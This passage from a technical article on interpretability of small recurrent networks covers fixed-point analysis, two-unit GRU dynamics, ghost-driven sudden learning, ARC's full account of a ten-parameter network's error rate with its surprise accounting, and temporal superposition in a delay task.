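A researcher can find fixed points exactly by solving $h = F(h, x)$ with each region's formula and checking whether the solution lies in that region. Suppose the input stays at 3. The top formula gives $b = 0$ and $a = 3 - a$, so the solution is (1.5, 0). There $a - b$ is 1.5, which is less than 3, so the solution lies in the top formula's region and is a fixed point. The bottom formula gives $a = 0$ and $b = -b - 3$, so the solution is (0, −1.5). There $a - b$ is also 1.5, which is not greater than 3, so the solution lies outside the bottom formula's region and is not a fixed point. A network with many units has too many regions to check one by one, so Eisenmann and colleagues built a search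 algorithm to handle such networks.

At (1.5, 0) the eigenvalues are −1 and 0, which is a borderline case. The state (1, 0) goes to (2, 0) and back, staying the same distance from the fixed point. If the input is 0 instead, the fixed point is the origin, which lies on the border between regions. It has no single Jacobian there, so the eigenvalue test doesn't apply. For a cycle that visits several regions, the researcher multiplies their Jacobians in the order of the visits and tests the product.

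Fixed points have little to do with how ARC's network finds the second-largest of two numbers, because the network stops after two steps, before its hidden state can settle. They are most useful for understanding networks that wait through a delay or read long sequences. For very short tasks, the individual arrows matter more.

The readout adds one more line to the plot, the decision line, where the logits for the two positions are equal. In the hand-built network the logits are $a - b$ for position 0 and $b - a$ for position 1, so the decision line is the diagonal $a = b$. The network outputs position 0 below the line and position 1 above it, and the gap between the logits grows with distance from the line. When the network reads 3 and then 1, the state moves from (3, 0) to (0, 2), crossing the line, but the answer depends only on the last state. With more than two answers and no readout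 bias, the decision lines divide the plane into wedges that meet at the origin.

### Each input has its own arrows

From the state (3, 0), the hand-built network goes to (0, 2) if the next input is 1, to (0, 0) if it is 3, and to (2, 0) if it is 5. No single arrow from (3, 0) is correct for every input. If there are only a few possible inputs, a researcher can overlay a set of arrows for each in a different colour. For example, in a task where a mouse chooses left or right and is either rewarded or not, there are four possible inputs and so four sets of arrows. If the input can be any number, the researcher has to pick a few representative values. Many studies draw only one set of arrows, with the input set to zero.

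Setting the input to zero worked for Maheswaranathan and colleagues because the average word in their data corresponds to an input very close to zero. They got the same results when they repeated the analysis around the average word. *Mechanistic Interpretability of RNNs emulating Hidden Markov Models* (Torre, Viscione and colleagues, 2025) describes networks for which this method would have failed badly. A hidden Markov model is a process that moves at random between hidden states, each of which produces outputs with its own probabilities. Torre and colleagues trained ReLU networks of 50 to 200 units to imitate such processes while receiving fresh random noise at every step. When they switched the noise off, every trajectory ended at the same fixed point, and nothing in the plot corresponded to the separate states of the process. With the noise on, the network's state travelled along closed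 orbits and slowed down in certain regions, each associated with a different output. Stronger noise made the orbits wider.

The opposite mistake is to assume that a real property of the weights explains how the network handles its input. Laurent and von Brecht (2016), in *A recurrent neural network without chaos*, trained a long short-term memory network (LSTM), another gated design, with 228 units on newspaper text. With all inputs at zero, the network was chaotic: two trajectories that started almost together soon diverged. With real text as input, even trajectories that started far apart came together after about 70 words, so the chaos had little bearing on what the network did with text.

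### What a two-unit GRU can and can't do

Jordan, Sokół and Park (2021), in *Gated Recurrent Units Viewed Through the Lens of Continuous Time Dynamical Systems*, set out to catalogue the arrangements of fixed points and cycles that a two-unit gated recurrent unit (GRU) network can have. Without input, its update rule is

$$h_{t+1} = z \odot h_t + (1 - z) \odot \tanh\big(U(r \odot h_t) + b\big),$$

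where $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. The update gate $z$ sets how much of the old state survives, and the reset gate $r$ sets how much the old state contributes to its replacement. Both are lists of numbers between 0 and 1 that the network computes afresh at each step. A constant input only adds a constant to the biases, so it moves the network to another entry in the same catalogue.

To make the analysis easier, Jordan and colleagues replaced the steps with continuous change:

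$$\dot h = (1 - z) \odot \big(\tanh(U(r \odot h) + b) - h\big).$$

They then held $z$ at one half, arguing that the update gate changes the speed of motion but not the layout. The gate doesn't move the fixed points, since $1 - z$ is never zero, but it can change their stability by slowing one unit more than the other. For example, if the two diagonal slopes at a spiral point are 1 and −2, the trace is −1 and the point is stable. If the gate slows the second unit to a quarter of its speed, the trace becomes 0.5 and the point becomes unstable.

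A single GRU unit has only three possible layouts. The most useful is a switch, with two stable points on either side of an unstable one. Two independent switches give nine fixed points, four of them stable, so the network can act as a machine whose inputs move it between four discrete states. When the units interact, many more layouts are possible. Jordan and colleagues found up to 11 fixed points, in a layout that can act as a machine with five states. They also found limit cycles, and they don't claim that their catalogue is complete.

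Some of these layouts occur only in a very narrow range of weights. In one example the researchers varied a single bias. At 0.051 the network had a stable point. At 0.0535 the point was unstable and a limit cycle surrounded it. At 0.054085 the cycle had grown until it ran into a saddle, and at 0.0542 the cycle was gone. The bias changed by only 0.0032 in total, so two networks with nearly equal weights can have very different plots.

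Jordan and colleagues never found a continuous attractor, meaning a true line or ring of fixed points. The closest they got was a short stretch along which the state moved extremely slowly. They then trained networks to predict the next 29 steps of a system from one starting observation, without further input. Two-unit GRUs learned the limit cycle of the FitzHugh-Nagumo model, a simple description of a firing neuron, and imitated a line attractor over a limited range. The two-unit GRUs failed to learn a ring attractor, which a network could use to store a compass heading. From several random starts, they learned a handful of separate fixed points instead. Networks with up to 16 units approximated the ring better. These results are good evidence that two-unit GRUs don't learn rings in practice, but they don't prove that no choice of weights could produce one.

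A more serious limitation is that people train and run GRUs in steps. Jordan and colleagues regard the extra complexity that steps bring as an artefact of numerical approximation, but it can change the answer even in their own examples. One of these sets all the gate weights and biases to zero and makes $U$ a rotation by 60 degrees multiplied by 3. In continuous time, the origin is a stable spiral. For the same weights in steps, both gates equal one half, and the Jacobian at the origin is

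$$J = \begin{pmatrix} 0.875 & -0.650 \\ 0.650 & 0.875 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The stepped network's Jacobian at the origin has trace 1.75 and determinant 1.1875. Since the determinant is above 1, the origin repels nearby states. It is also the only fixed point, so the stepped network never comes to rest. Running in steps also allows chaos, which the catalogue leaves out because a continuous system can't be chaotic in two dimensions. Laurent and von Brecht give an example of a two-unit GRU that is chaotic when it runs in steps. The catalogue is a good guide to what to look for in a trained GRU, but the plot should come from the stepped rule.

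### Ghosts and sudden learning

A series of plots made during training can show what changed when a network improved. The loss of an RNN often stays level for a long time and then drops abruptly. One explanation is that the network went through a bifurcation, a change in the number or stability of its fixed points or cycles as the weights vary. Eisenmann and colleagues proved that in a class of ReLU networks, some bifurcations make the slope of the loss grow without limit and others make it vanish. Dinc and colleagues found that a network can improve suddenly without a bifurcation.

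Their explanation starts from the saddle-node bifurcation, in which a stable fixed point and an unstable one move together, merge and disappear. Just after they disappear, the state still slows down as it passes the place where they were. Dinc and colleagues call this slow spot a ghost if it also draws in trajectories from the sides. Near it, a single equation describes the motion along the slow direction:

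$$\dot\kappa = r + \kappa^2.$$

For negative $r$ there are two fixed points, at $\pm\sqrt{-r}$. For positive $r$ there are none, but the speed at $\kappa = 0$ is only $r$. The solution starting there is $\kappa(t) = \sqrt{r}\tan(\sqrt{r}\,t)$, which reaches infinity at $t = \pi/(2\sqrt{r})$. An $r$ of 0.01 gives a delay of about 16 time units, and an $r$ of 0.0001 gives about 157. A network can therefore set the length of a delay by adjusting how far $r$ is above zero, the value at which a fixed point forms.

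Suppose the task is to output 0 until time $T$ and then 1 until time $2T$, and the output switches when $\kappa$ shoots off. The best value is $r^* = \pi^2/4T^2$, and the loss is

$$L(r) = \begin{cases} \left| T - \dfrac{\pi}{2\sqrt{r}} \right| & \text{if } r \ge r^*/4, \\ T & \text{if } r < r^*/4. \end{cases}$$

Above $r^*$, the slope is $\pi/(4r^{3/2})$, so it is about 32 times steeper near $r^*$ than at $10r^*$, where Dinc and colleagues started their runs. Gradient descent therefore starts slowly and then speeds up sharply, although $r$ stays positive throughout and no fixed point appears or disappears.

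Because the slope is steep, a training step can also be large enough to move $r$ past the optimum to below $r^*/4$, where the output never switches during the trial. Small changes to $r$ there don't affect the loss, so the slope is zero and learning stops. Dinc and colleagues call this region a no-learning zone. In the simple model, the largest safe step size is $3\pi^4/(32T^5)$, so doubling the delay divides it by 32.

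Full networks behaved similarly. A rank-one network that learned the delay with a small step size had exactly one fixed point after every epoch (a round of training), and its loss still dropped suddenly when a ghost formed. With a larger step size, a pair of fixed points appeared, the state got stuck, and the slope of the loss fell to almost zero. Of 100 rank-one networks trained with a large step size, 48 ended up in a no-learning zone. To test the explanation, the researchers made these networks' outputs less confident, so that they no longer gave wrong answers with near certainty. This restored a usable slope and let the networks recover.

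The two-dimensional plots come from rank-two networks with 100 units. In one task, the network received a cue of +1 or −1 for 10 milliseconds, had to wait 50 milliseconds, and then had to report the cue. The loss dropped sharply twice. At the first drop, two stable points appeared, one on each side of the decision line. The network could now distinguish the cues, but it answered too early. At the second drop, two ghosts formed near the decision line, one on the route for each cue, and they held the state back until it was time to answer. The loss curve alone could not show that the first drop came with a bifurcation and the second with ghosts.

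In a harder task, the network had to report whether two cues matched. The plots show loops with ghosts close by. The state stayed near a ghost until the second cue either pushed it onto a larger loop, which produced the output for a match, or left it on a smaller one. Dinc and colleagues drew the arrows with the input set to zero. This suits the delay, when no cue is present, but the arrows don't show the second cue's push, which decides the answer.

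Ghosts also appeared in networks without the rank restriction, but they did not fully explain how those networks worked. In one such network trained on the single-cue task, a ghost delayed the response to one of the cues. For the other cue, the trajectory instead took a curved detour through the high-dimensional state space.

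## A ten-parameter network explained in full

*AlgZoo* has four families of models, one for each task. ARC has spent by far the most time on the networks that find the position of the second-largest number in a sequence. One of these networks has two hidden units and reads two numbers. It is small enough that a person can work out from its ten weights how often it will be wrong.

The two numbers are drawn independently from a standard normal distribution. With only two numbers, the network's task is to find the smaller one, and it fails on about 1 pair in 13,000. ARC set out to explain why it fails so rarely, and the explanation led to a similar network, built by hand, that never fails. This hand-built network is the one traced earlier on the inputs 3 and 1.

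### The weights after rescaling

The hidden state starts at zero, so the whole computation is

$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{hi}x_0),\quad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{hh}h_1 + W_{hi}x_1),\quad \text{logits} = W_{oh}h_2.$$

$W_{hi}$ holds two of the ten weights, and $W_{hh}$ and $W_{oh}$ hold four each. Training leaves them with untidy values, but some of the untidiness has no effect. For any positive number $c$, $\mathrm{ReLU}(cz) = c\,\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$. Dividing every weight into a hidden unit by $c$ and multiplying every weight out of it by $c$ therefore leaves the logits as they were. If $c$ is the size of the unit's input weight, the input weight becomes +1 or −1. For example, a unit with an input weight of 4 and a readout weight of 0.5 turns into one with an input weight of 1 and a readout weight of 2. (A unit's weight to itself goes both into and out of it, so it doesn't change.)

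Rescaling can't change a sign. It is therefore a fact about the trained network that one unit has a positive input weight and the other a negative one. After rescaling, the weights have the form

$$W_{hi}=\begin{pmatrix}+1\\-1\end{pmatrix},\quad W_{hh}=\begin{pmatrix}-p&q\\r&-s\end{pmatrix},\quad W_{oh}=\begin{pmatrix}u&-v\\-w&z\end{pmatrix}.$$

All eight letters stand for positive numbers. ARC found that $p$ and $s$ are at most 1 and that $q$ and $r$ are at least 1. The readout weights can have any size. These ranges are enough to explain most of the network's behaviour.

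The choice depends only on the difference between the two logits. Write $\Delta$ for the logit of position 1 minus the logit of position 0, and $h_a$ and $h_b$ for the two entries of the final state. Then

$$\Delta = -\alpha h_a + \beta h_b, \qquad \alpha = u + w,\quad \beta = v + z.$$

The network is right if $\Delta$ is positive when $x_0 > x_1$ and negative when $x_1 > x_0$.

### Six regions of the input plane

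After the first step the state is $(x_0, 0)$ if $x_0$ is positive and $(0, -x_0)$ if it is negative. On the state-space plot, positive first numbers land on the horizontal axis and negative ones on the vertical axis. The second step then computes these sums, before the ReLU:

$$\begin{aligned} x_0 > 0:&\quad (x_1 - p x_0,\ \ r x_0 - x_1)\\ x_0 < 0:&\quad (x_1 - q x_0,\ \ s x_0 - x_1) \end{aligned}$$

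In both cases the first unit computes roughly $x_1 - x_0$ and the second roughly $x_0 - x_1$. At least one of the two sums is positive whenever the numbers differ. For a positive $x_0$, the first unit is active when $x_1 > p x_0$ and the second when $x_1 < r x_0$. Since $p \le 1 \le r$, at least one of these conditions holds whenever $x_1 \ne x_0$. The argument for a negative $x_0$ is the same with $q$ and $s$.

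The form of $\Delta$ follows from the signs. The number $x_1$ enters the first sum with a plus sign, which the readout multiplies by $-\alpha$, and the second with a minus sign, which the readout multiplies by $\beta$. Whichever units are active, its coefficient in $\Delta$ is negative. The signs for $x_0$ are the other way round, so its coefficient is positive. On every linear region, therefore,

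$$\Delta = a_0x_0 - a_1x_1, \qquad a_0, a_1 > 0.$$

There are six regions, all of them wedges with their points at the origin. ARC colours them by which coefficient is larger.

| Sign of $x_0$ | Range of $x_1$ | Active units | $a_0$ | $a_1$ | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| + | above $r x_0$ | first | $\alpha p$ | $\alpha$ | blue |
| + | from $p x_0$ to $r x_0$ | both | $\alpha p + \beta r$ | $\alpha + \beta$ | yellow |
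| + | below $p x_0$ | second | $\beta r$ | $\beta$ | green |
| − | above $s x_0$ | first | $\alpha q$ | $\alpha$ | green |
| − | from $q x_0$ to $s x_0$ | both | $\alpha q + \beta s$ | $\alpha + \beta$ | yellow |
| − | below $q x_0$ | second | $\beta s$ | $\beta$ | blue |

In the blue regions $a_0$ is the smaller coefficient, and in the green regions it is the larger. The network is always right in these four regions. In the green region with positive $x_0$, for example, $x_1$ is below $p x_0$ and so below $x_0$. Since $r x_0$ is at least $x_0$, the difference $\Delta = \beta(r x_0 - x_1)$ is positive, and the network chooses position 1, which holds the smaller number. The other three regions work the same way. The weights only have to be in the right ranges.

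The two yellow regions lie on either side of the diagonal $x_0 = x_1$, where the two numbers are close, and here the ranges aren't enough. Suppose $x_0$ is positive. The first unit's value is $x_1 - p x_0$, which is too high by $(1-p)x_0$ as a measure of $x_1 - x_0$. The second unit's value is too high by $(r-1)x_0$ as a measure of $x_0 - x_1$. The readout weighs these excesses against each other, and they cancel if

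$$\alpha(1-p) = \beta(r-1).$$

For negative $x_0$, the condition is $\alpha(q-1) = \beta(1-s)$. Each condition is equivalent to $a_0 = a_1$ in its yellow region. In the trained network, the conditions hold to within about 1 part in 2,048.

The same conditions can also be seen in the plane of hidden states. Pairs tied at a positive value $t$ end at $((1-p)t,\ (r-1)t)$, and pairs tied at $-t$ end at $((q-1)t,\ (1-s)t)$. As $t$ grows, these final states move out from the origin along two rays. The decision line, where $\alpha h_a = \beta h_b$, is a third ray in the same quarter of the plane. A network with weights in these ranges is perfect if both rays of ties lie on the decision line, and training has brought them very close to it.

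### From a small mismatch to the error rate

Within a yellow region, $\Delta$ has the right sign at both edges, because it is continuous and the neighbouring regions are always right. It changes sign along the line $a_0x_0 = a_1x_1$, which has slope $a_0/a_1$. If that slope is $1 + \delta$, the network is wrong only in the sliver between this line and the diagonal. The angle of the sliver is

$$\left|\arctan(1+\delta) - \frac{\pi}{4}\right| \approx \frac{|\delta|}{2}.$$

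Pairs of independent standard normal numbers are equally likely to lie in any direction from the origin, so the chance of landing in a sliver is its angle divided by $2\pi$. There are two slivers, one in each yellow region. If both have a mismatch of $2^{-11}$, their angles add up to $2^{-11}$, and the error rate is

$$\frac{2^{-11}}{2\pi} = \frac{1}{2\pi \times 2^{11}} \approx \frac{1}{13{,}000}.$$

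ARC reports that this is very close to the measured rate. The derivation also shows that mistakes happen only when the two numbers have the same sign and differ by less than about 0.05%.

The error rate depends on the normal distribution, but the six regions don't. If the test contained only positive pairs whose second number was within 0.1% of the first, with every ratio in that range equally likely, the same mismatch would make the network wrong about a quarter of the time. The accuracy on normally distributed pairs alone would give no reason to expect this.

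### The hand-built twin

Setting all eight letters to 1 gives ARC's hand-built weights, with which $W_{hh}$ turns a state $(a, b)$ into $(b - a,\ a - b)$. The proof that this network is always right takes a few lines. After the first step, the state is $(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_0), \mathrm{ReLU}(-x_0))$. For any number, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-x) = x$, so multiplying the state by $W_{hh}$ gives $(-x_0, x_0)$. The second input adds $(x_1, -x_1)$, and the final state is

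$$h_2 = \big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_0),\ \mathrm{ReLU}(x_0 - x_1)\big).$$

By the same identity, the readout turns this into logits of $x_1 - x_0$ for position 0 and $x_0 - x_1$ for position 1. The smaller number therefore gets the larger logit, except in a tie, which has probability zero.

Two pairs, one positive and one negative, show both routes through the plane:

| Pair | State after the first number | Sum at the second step | Final state | Logits | Choice |
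|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 1.2 | (0.5, 0) | (0.7, −0.7) | (0.7, 0) | 0.7, −0.7 | position 0 |
| −0.4, −1 | (0, 0.4) | (−0.6, 0.6) | (0, 0.6) | −0.6, 0.6 | position 1 |

The sign of the first number determines which axis the hidden state lands on. The second number then moves the state to an axis that depends only on which number was smaller, at a distance from the origin equal to the gap between the two numbers.

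The trained network's ten parameters have the same signs as its twin's, and its recurrent weights fall on the predicted sides of 1. The two networks differ in their yellow regions. In the twin, $p$ and $r$ both equal 1, so the borders $x_1 = p x_0$ and $x_1 = r x_0$ coincide, leaving no yellow region between them. The same is true for negative $x_0$. At most one of the twin's units is therefore active at the end, and no errors need to cancel. In the trained network, both units are active for close pairs, and the right answer depends on errors cancelling, which they do only approximately.

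That doesn't mean the trained weights are nearly the twin's weights. Many other networks are perfect too, including this one, which keeps the twin's input and readout weights:

$$W_{hh}=\begin{pmatrix}-0.5&1.25\\1.5&-0.75\end{pmatrix}.$$

Both $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are 2, and both conditions hold exactly (0.5 balances 0.5, and 0.25 balances 0.25). On the pair 1 and 1.2, the final state is (0.7, 0.3), well away from either axis, and the network correctly chooses position 0. If the 1.5 were 1.6, the balance would fail, and the pair 1 and 1.04 would end at (0.54, 0.56), where the network would wrongly choose position 1.

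Rescaling leaves eight free weights, and a perfect network has to meet only two conditions, so the perfect networks form a six-dimensional family. The trained network is close to some member of this family, and the twin is the member that is easiest to write down. A researcher who looked for the twin's weights in the trained network might have found a poor match and wrongly concluded that the network worked in some other way.

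### Comparing the estimate with sampling

The derivation above is a mechanistic estimate, since it deduces the error rate from the weights. One of ARC's two standards for judging such estimates is how their squared error compares with that of random sampling for the same amount of computation.

Sampling estimates the error rate by running the network on random pairs and counting its mistakes. If the true rate is $e$, an estimate from $N$ pairs is typically off by about $\sqrt{e/N}$. With 13,000 pairs, that is about 1 in 13,000, as large as the rate itself, and the network would make no mistakes in about 37% of such runs. Measuring the rate to within about 10% would take around 1.3 million pairs. Each pair takes 12 multiplications, so even the run of 13,000 needs about 156,000. Using the explanation to estimate the rate from the weights takes only a few dozen operations. The researcher can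 also get the exact rate this way by computing $a_0$ and $a_1$ for the two yellow regions and adding up the exact angles of the slivers.

ARC conjectures that something similar is possible for every network. ARC's *Competing with sampling* calls this the matching sampling principle. Let $f_\theta(c, x)$ be the output of a network with weights $\theta$, where $x$ is a random input and $c$ is a second input that sets the context. The principle holds that an estimator $G$ exists which, given a suitable explanation $\pi$ of the network, satisfies

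$$\mathbb{E}_c\Big[\big(G(\theta,\pi,c,\varepsilon) - \mathbb{E}_x f_\theta(c,x)\big)^2\Big] \le \varepsilon^2\, \mathbb{E}_c\big[\mathrm{Var}_x f_\theta(c,x)\big]$$

in about the time it takes to run the network $1/\varepsilon^2$ times. The right-hand side is the squared error to expect from averaging that many samples. The explanation may be at most a constant factor longer than the list of weights. The context closes a loophole. Without it, the explanation could simply contain the answer and the estimator could copy it out. A short explanation can't list the answers for every possible context.

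The estimator must also be mechanistic, a word that ARC uses without a formal definition. ARC's working rule is never to assume that unexamined behaviour resembles examined behaviour. Suppose a rough argument suggests that a network with $2^n$ possible inputs has an average output of 0, and the network then outputs 1 on a hundred inputs. Sampling would put the average at 1. A mechanistic estimator would put it at $100/2^n$ until there was a reason to expect the same output on other inputs. The rule also applies to parts of a network, so two units that rise and fall together on a hundred inputs can't be assumed to do so on the next.

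The rule makes most sense for failures too rare to show up in a sample. ARC gives the example of a catastrophe that occurs only if three conditions hold at once, each with a probability of one in a million. If the network's structure showed that the conditions were independent, we could estimate each probability from about a million samples and multiply them to get $10^{-18}$, whereas direct sampling would need about $10^{18}$ runs.

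So far the principle has the best support in untrained networks. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) studied multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) with random weights, which pass an input through a series of layers and have no memory. Their method starts from the known input distribution and approximates the means, variances and higher-order statistics of each layer in turn. For networks of width $n$ and fixed depth, they proved that it can reach a small squared error $\varepsilon^2$ in time proportional to $n/\varepsilon^2$, whereas sampling takes time proportional to $n^2/\varepsilon^2$. The proof assumes polynomial activation functions, but the method also worked with ReLU. On networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, it beat sampling across amounts of computation spanning seven orders of magnitude, in some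 cases by a factor of more than 100.

Trained networks are harder because the estimator has to find and use the structure that training created. ARC expects even random recurrent networks to be much harder than random MLPs, because recurrent networks use the same weights at every step. The ten-parameter network is both trained and recurrent. Researchers could still find all of its structure by hand, but ARC has no general method that would have found it.

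### Surprise accounting

The other standard measures how much remains unexplained. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* defines it as a sum:

$$\text{total surprise} = \text{surprise of the explanation} + \text{surprise given the explanation}.$$

Both terms are measured in bits, where one bit is the surprise of a yes-or-no check that was equally likely to go either way. The first term counts the checks that had to come out right for the explanation to hold, and the second measures how unlikely the behaviour still is given the explanation.

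ARC illustrates this with a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates that has eight inputs and outputs TRUE for all 256 combinations. With no explanation, each TRUE adds one bit, for a total of 256. Noticing that the last gate is an OR adds one bit but makes each TRUE less surprising, because an OR gate with random inputs outputs TRUE three-quarters of the time. The total falls to about 107. A full explanation is that the bottom half of the circuit is the exact negation of the top half, and the last gate, an OR, joins the two. Checking this takes 23 bits, and that is the total because the outputs are then no longer surprising.

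For the ten-parameter network, ARC counts as follows:

| Check | Bits |
|---|---|
| Signs of the ten weights, and whether each of the four recurrent weights is above or below 1 in size | 14 |
| Which coefficient is larger in each blue and green region | 4 |
| The two coefficients agree to 1 part in $2^{11}$ in each yellow region | 22 |
| Total | 40 |

Rescaling adds no surprise because it works for any weights. Deriving the form of $\Delta$ from the signs and sizes also adds none. The surprise given the explanation is close to zero because the calculation is almost exact.

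The count could be lower. In the table of regions, the coefficients in the blue and green regions are $\alpha p$ against $\alpha$, $\beta r$ against $\beta$, $\alpha q$ against $\alpha$ and $\beta s$ against $\beta$. Which coefficient in each pair is larger depends only on whether $p$, $r$, $q$ and $s$ are above or below 1, and the first 14 bits already include those checks. Removing these duplicates lowers the total to 36. The argument also uses the readout weights only through $\alpha$ and $\beta$, so two sign checks could replace four, which would lower the total to 34.

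These savings matter little because the threshold for the total is itself uncertain. ARC regards a network as fully understood if the total surprise is no more than the number of bits of optimisation used to select it, which roughly measures how unlikely it is that weights picked at random would give such a good network. Nobody has measured that number for this network. ARC argues that 40 bits is plausible, since training probably had to make the yellow coefficients nearly equal, and on that basis it is fairly comfortable calling the network fully understood. The yellow regions account for more than half of the total under any of these counts.

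The size of each entry also depends on a judgement about what else could have happened. For example, a sign adds one bit only if positive and negative were equally likely beforehand. This judgement hardly affects the conclusion for a small network, but it makes surprise accounting difficult to turn into an exact test.

### Why checking every region doesn't scale

ARC describes its analysis as "pretty 'brute force'" because it goes through the linear regions one by one. That is acceptable with six regions, but the number of regions grows exponentially with depth, and each additional item in a recurrent network adds a layer of depth. This network has two regions after the first number, one for each sign, and six after the second. If each further item also tripled the number of regions, there would be 39,366 after ten items. At one bit of surprise per region, the explanation would contain 39,366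 bits, far more than the weights could account for. Even a network with 432 parameters, stored at 32 bits each, has only 13,824 bits of weights, and training can't have put in more optimisation than the weights can hold.

Such an explanation would also fail the other standard, because checking all those regions would take longer than sampling. ARC therefore wouldn't accept a region-by-region account of a much deeper network as full understanding, even if it were entirely correct. ARC had to look for shortcuts when it analyzed the 32- and 432-parameter networks.

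### Is an accuracy estimate the same as understanding?

Many interpretability researchers would say that an explanation must do more than reproduce a model's outputs. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) call an explanation behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the model, and explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps also match the model's internal activity at each layer. They regard explanatory faithfulness as the goal of the field. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026) draws the same distinction and adds that matching the internal steps requires breaking the model into meaningful components.

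As an explanation of the trained network, the hand-built twin is almost perfectly faithful to behaviour, predicting the right choice on all but about 1 pair in 13,000. But it gets the mechanism wrong for close pairs, because it leaves one unit at zero when both are active in the trained network and so misses the cancellation that those answers depend on. The analysis of the six regions is faithful to both behaviour and mechanism, because it gives the value of each unit at each step for every input.

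Researchers also disagree about who an explanation is for. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that mechanistic interpretability can succeed only if people can understand the algorithms that networks learn. ARC does not rely on people being able to understand them. In *Low probability estimation*, a talk on ARC's research, Hilton (2025) describes an explanation as a formal object that somebody feeds into an algorithm, and concedes that "explanation" may be a poor word for something a human might not understand. Asked how this differs from the usual definition of a mechanistic explanation, he answered that defining "mechanistic" was a big part of the project. ARC also says that "interpretability" may not be the best name for its approach.

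Hilton favors the standard because it ties explanations to something useful. ARC had previously set formal requirements in terms of bits of surprise, and he found it confusing to say why those particular requirements were necessary. An explanation that lets people estimate the chance of a rare failure has an obvious use. A numerical test also helps when two plausible explanations conflict. In *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), Ayonrinde and Jaburi recall that different teams produced two apparently valid explanations of the same model whose mechanisms contradicted each other. They conclude that the field needs systematic criteria for choosing between explanations. Of the four methods they assess, they single out one as promising. ARC has supported this method, in which researchers turn an explanation into a proof that the model's accuracy is at least some figure.

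*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) tested that method on 151 small transformers trained to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. It compared 102 ways of proving a lower bound on accuracy. Running a model on every possible input gave the exact accuracy, which averaged 99.92%, but took about $2^{47}$ arithmetic operations and required no understanding of how the model worked. A proof that used some of the models' structure needed about $2^{25}$ operations and guaranteed 95.3%. Another, which relied on more of the structure, needed about $2^{21}$ and guaranteed 70%. Shorter proofs needed more understanding of the model, and more faithful explanations gave tighter bounds.

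These results support measuring understanding numerically, but accuracy can't be the only measure, because the exhaustive check would then be the best explanation. The amount of computation has to count as well, as it does in both of ARC's standards. Even then, the 70% bound partly reflects how strict proofs are. A proof has to allow for the worst case in every interaction it doesn't explain, and ARC thinks this makes proofs unworkable for large networks. ARC's estimates instead treat unexplained parts as independent until someone points out a connection between them. For the same transformers, these estimates were much closer to the true accuracy than the proven bounds were.

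A good estimate that takes little compute is strong evidence that somebody has found the structure that matters for accuracy, and it is harder to get by luck than a convincing story. But it is evidence about only one quantity on one distribution of inputs. In the ten-parameter network, the figure of 1 in 13,000 came from knowing the six regions. The regions also show which pairs the network gets wrong and how to repair it, and nobody could work out either from the figure alone, however accurate it was.

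## How two hidden units remember a delayed input

In the $k$-delay task, a network must output at time $t$ the number it read at time $t-k$, or 0 during the first $k$ steps. It doesn't have to calculate anything from the numbers, so the task tests little besides memory, and $k$ determines how much the network must remember.

Sharma and colleagues make most of the inputs zero. Each input is nonzero with probability $p$, independently of the others, and a nonzero input is a random number between 0 and 1. They acknowledge that the independence and rarity of nonzero inputs may both be strong assumptions. Rarity matters a lot in what follows, because two units can remember isolated events far better than a steady stream.

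### One direction for each age

The simplest case is a fully linear network. Let $h_t$ now be the hidden state just after the network reads $x_t$. With recurrent weights $W_h$, input weights $w_x$ and readout $w_y$,

$$h_t = W_h h_{t-1} + w_x x_t, \qquad \hat y_t = w_y^\top h_t.$$

An input enters along $w_x$, and each later step multiplies it by $W_h$ once more. Starting from zero, the state is therefore a sum over the ages of past inputs:

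$$h_t = \sum_{s=0}^{t-1} w_s\, x_{t-s}, \qquad w_s = W_h^s w_x.$$

The vector $w_s$ is the feature direction for age $s$. An input of 4 contributes $4w_0$ to the state when it arrives, $4w_1$ one step later, and so on, so the direction in which the network stores a number depends on the number's age. The output is $\sum_s a_s x_{t-s}$, where $a_s = w_y^\top w_s$ is the projection of $w_s$ onto the readout. A perfect network would have $a_k = 1$ and every other $a_s$ equal to zero.

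Here is a small example for a delay of 2:

$$W_h=\begin{pmatrix}0.5&-0.5\\0.5&0.5\end{pmatrix},\quad w_x=\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix},\quad w_y=\begin{pmatrix}0\\2\end{pmatrix}.$$

| Age $s$ | Feature direction $w_s$ | Projection $a_s$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | 0 |
| 1 | (0.5, 0.5) | 1 |
| 2 (due) | (0, 0.5) | 1 |
| 3 | (−0.25, 0.25) | 0.5 |
| 4 | (−0.25, 0) | 0 |
| 5 | (−0.125, −0.125) | −0.25 |

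Each step turns a stored input by 45 degrees and shrinks it to about 71% of its length. A delay of 2 means storing three inputs at once, but a plane has only two independent directions, so some combination of the three always cancels out. Here $w_1 = \tfrac12 w_0 + w_2$. In general, a delay of $k$ means storing $k+1$ inputs in two dimensions. Sharma and colleagues call it temporal superposition when a model stores inputs from more time steps than it has dimensions, in overlapping directions.

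### Two kinds of interference

Suppose the example network reads a single 4 and then zeros. The right outputs are 0, 0, 4, 0, 0, but the network produces 0, 4, 4, 2, 0, and then small negative numbers. The first 4 comes out one step early because $w_1$ already projects onto the readout. This is projection interference, in which the readout picks up an input of the wrong age. The state is still unambiguous, since it is (2, 2) one step after the 4 arrives and (0, 2) when the 4 is due, and a different readout could separate the two.

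The sequences 4, 0, 2 and 0, 4, 0 both leave the network at (2, 2). Starting at this step, it should output 4, 0, 2 in the first case and 0, 4, 0 in the second. But because the state is the same, the outputs will be the same too, whatever the readout. This is composition interference, in which several stored inputs add up to a state that looks like a different input. Sharma (2025) points out in *The Computational Role of Complex Representations in RNNs*, the master's thesis that preceded the paper, that this interference can act as a shift in time, making inputs at the first and third steps look like one input at the second.

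Projection interference can occur with only one nonzero input, while composition interference requires at least two in memory together. The chance that two particular inputs are both nonzero is $p^2$, so composition interference declines much faster than projection interference as nonzero inputs become rarer.

### The four terms of the loss

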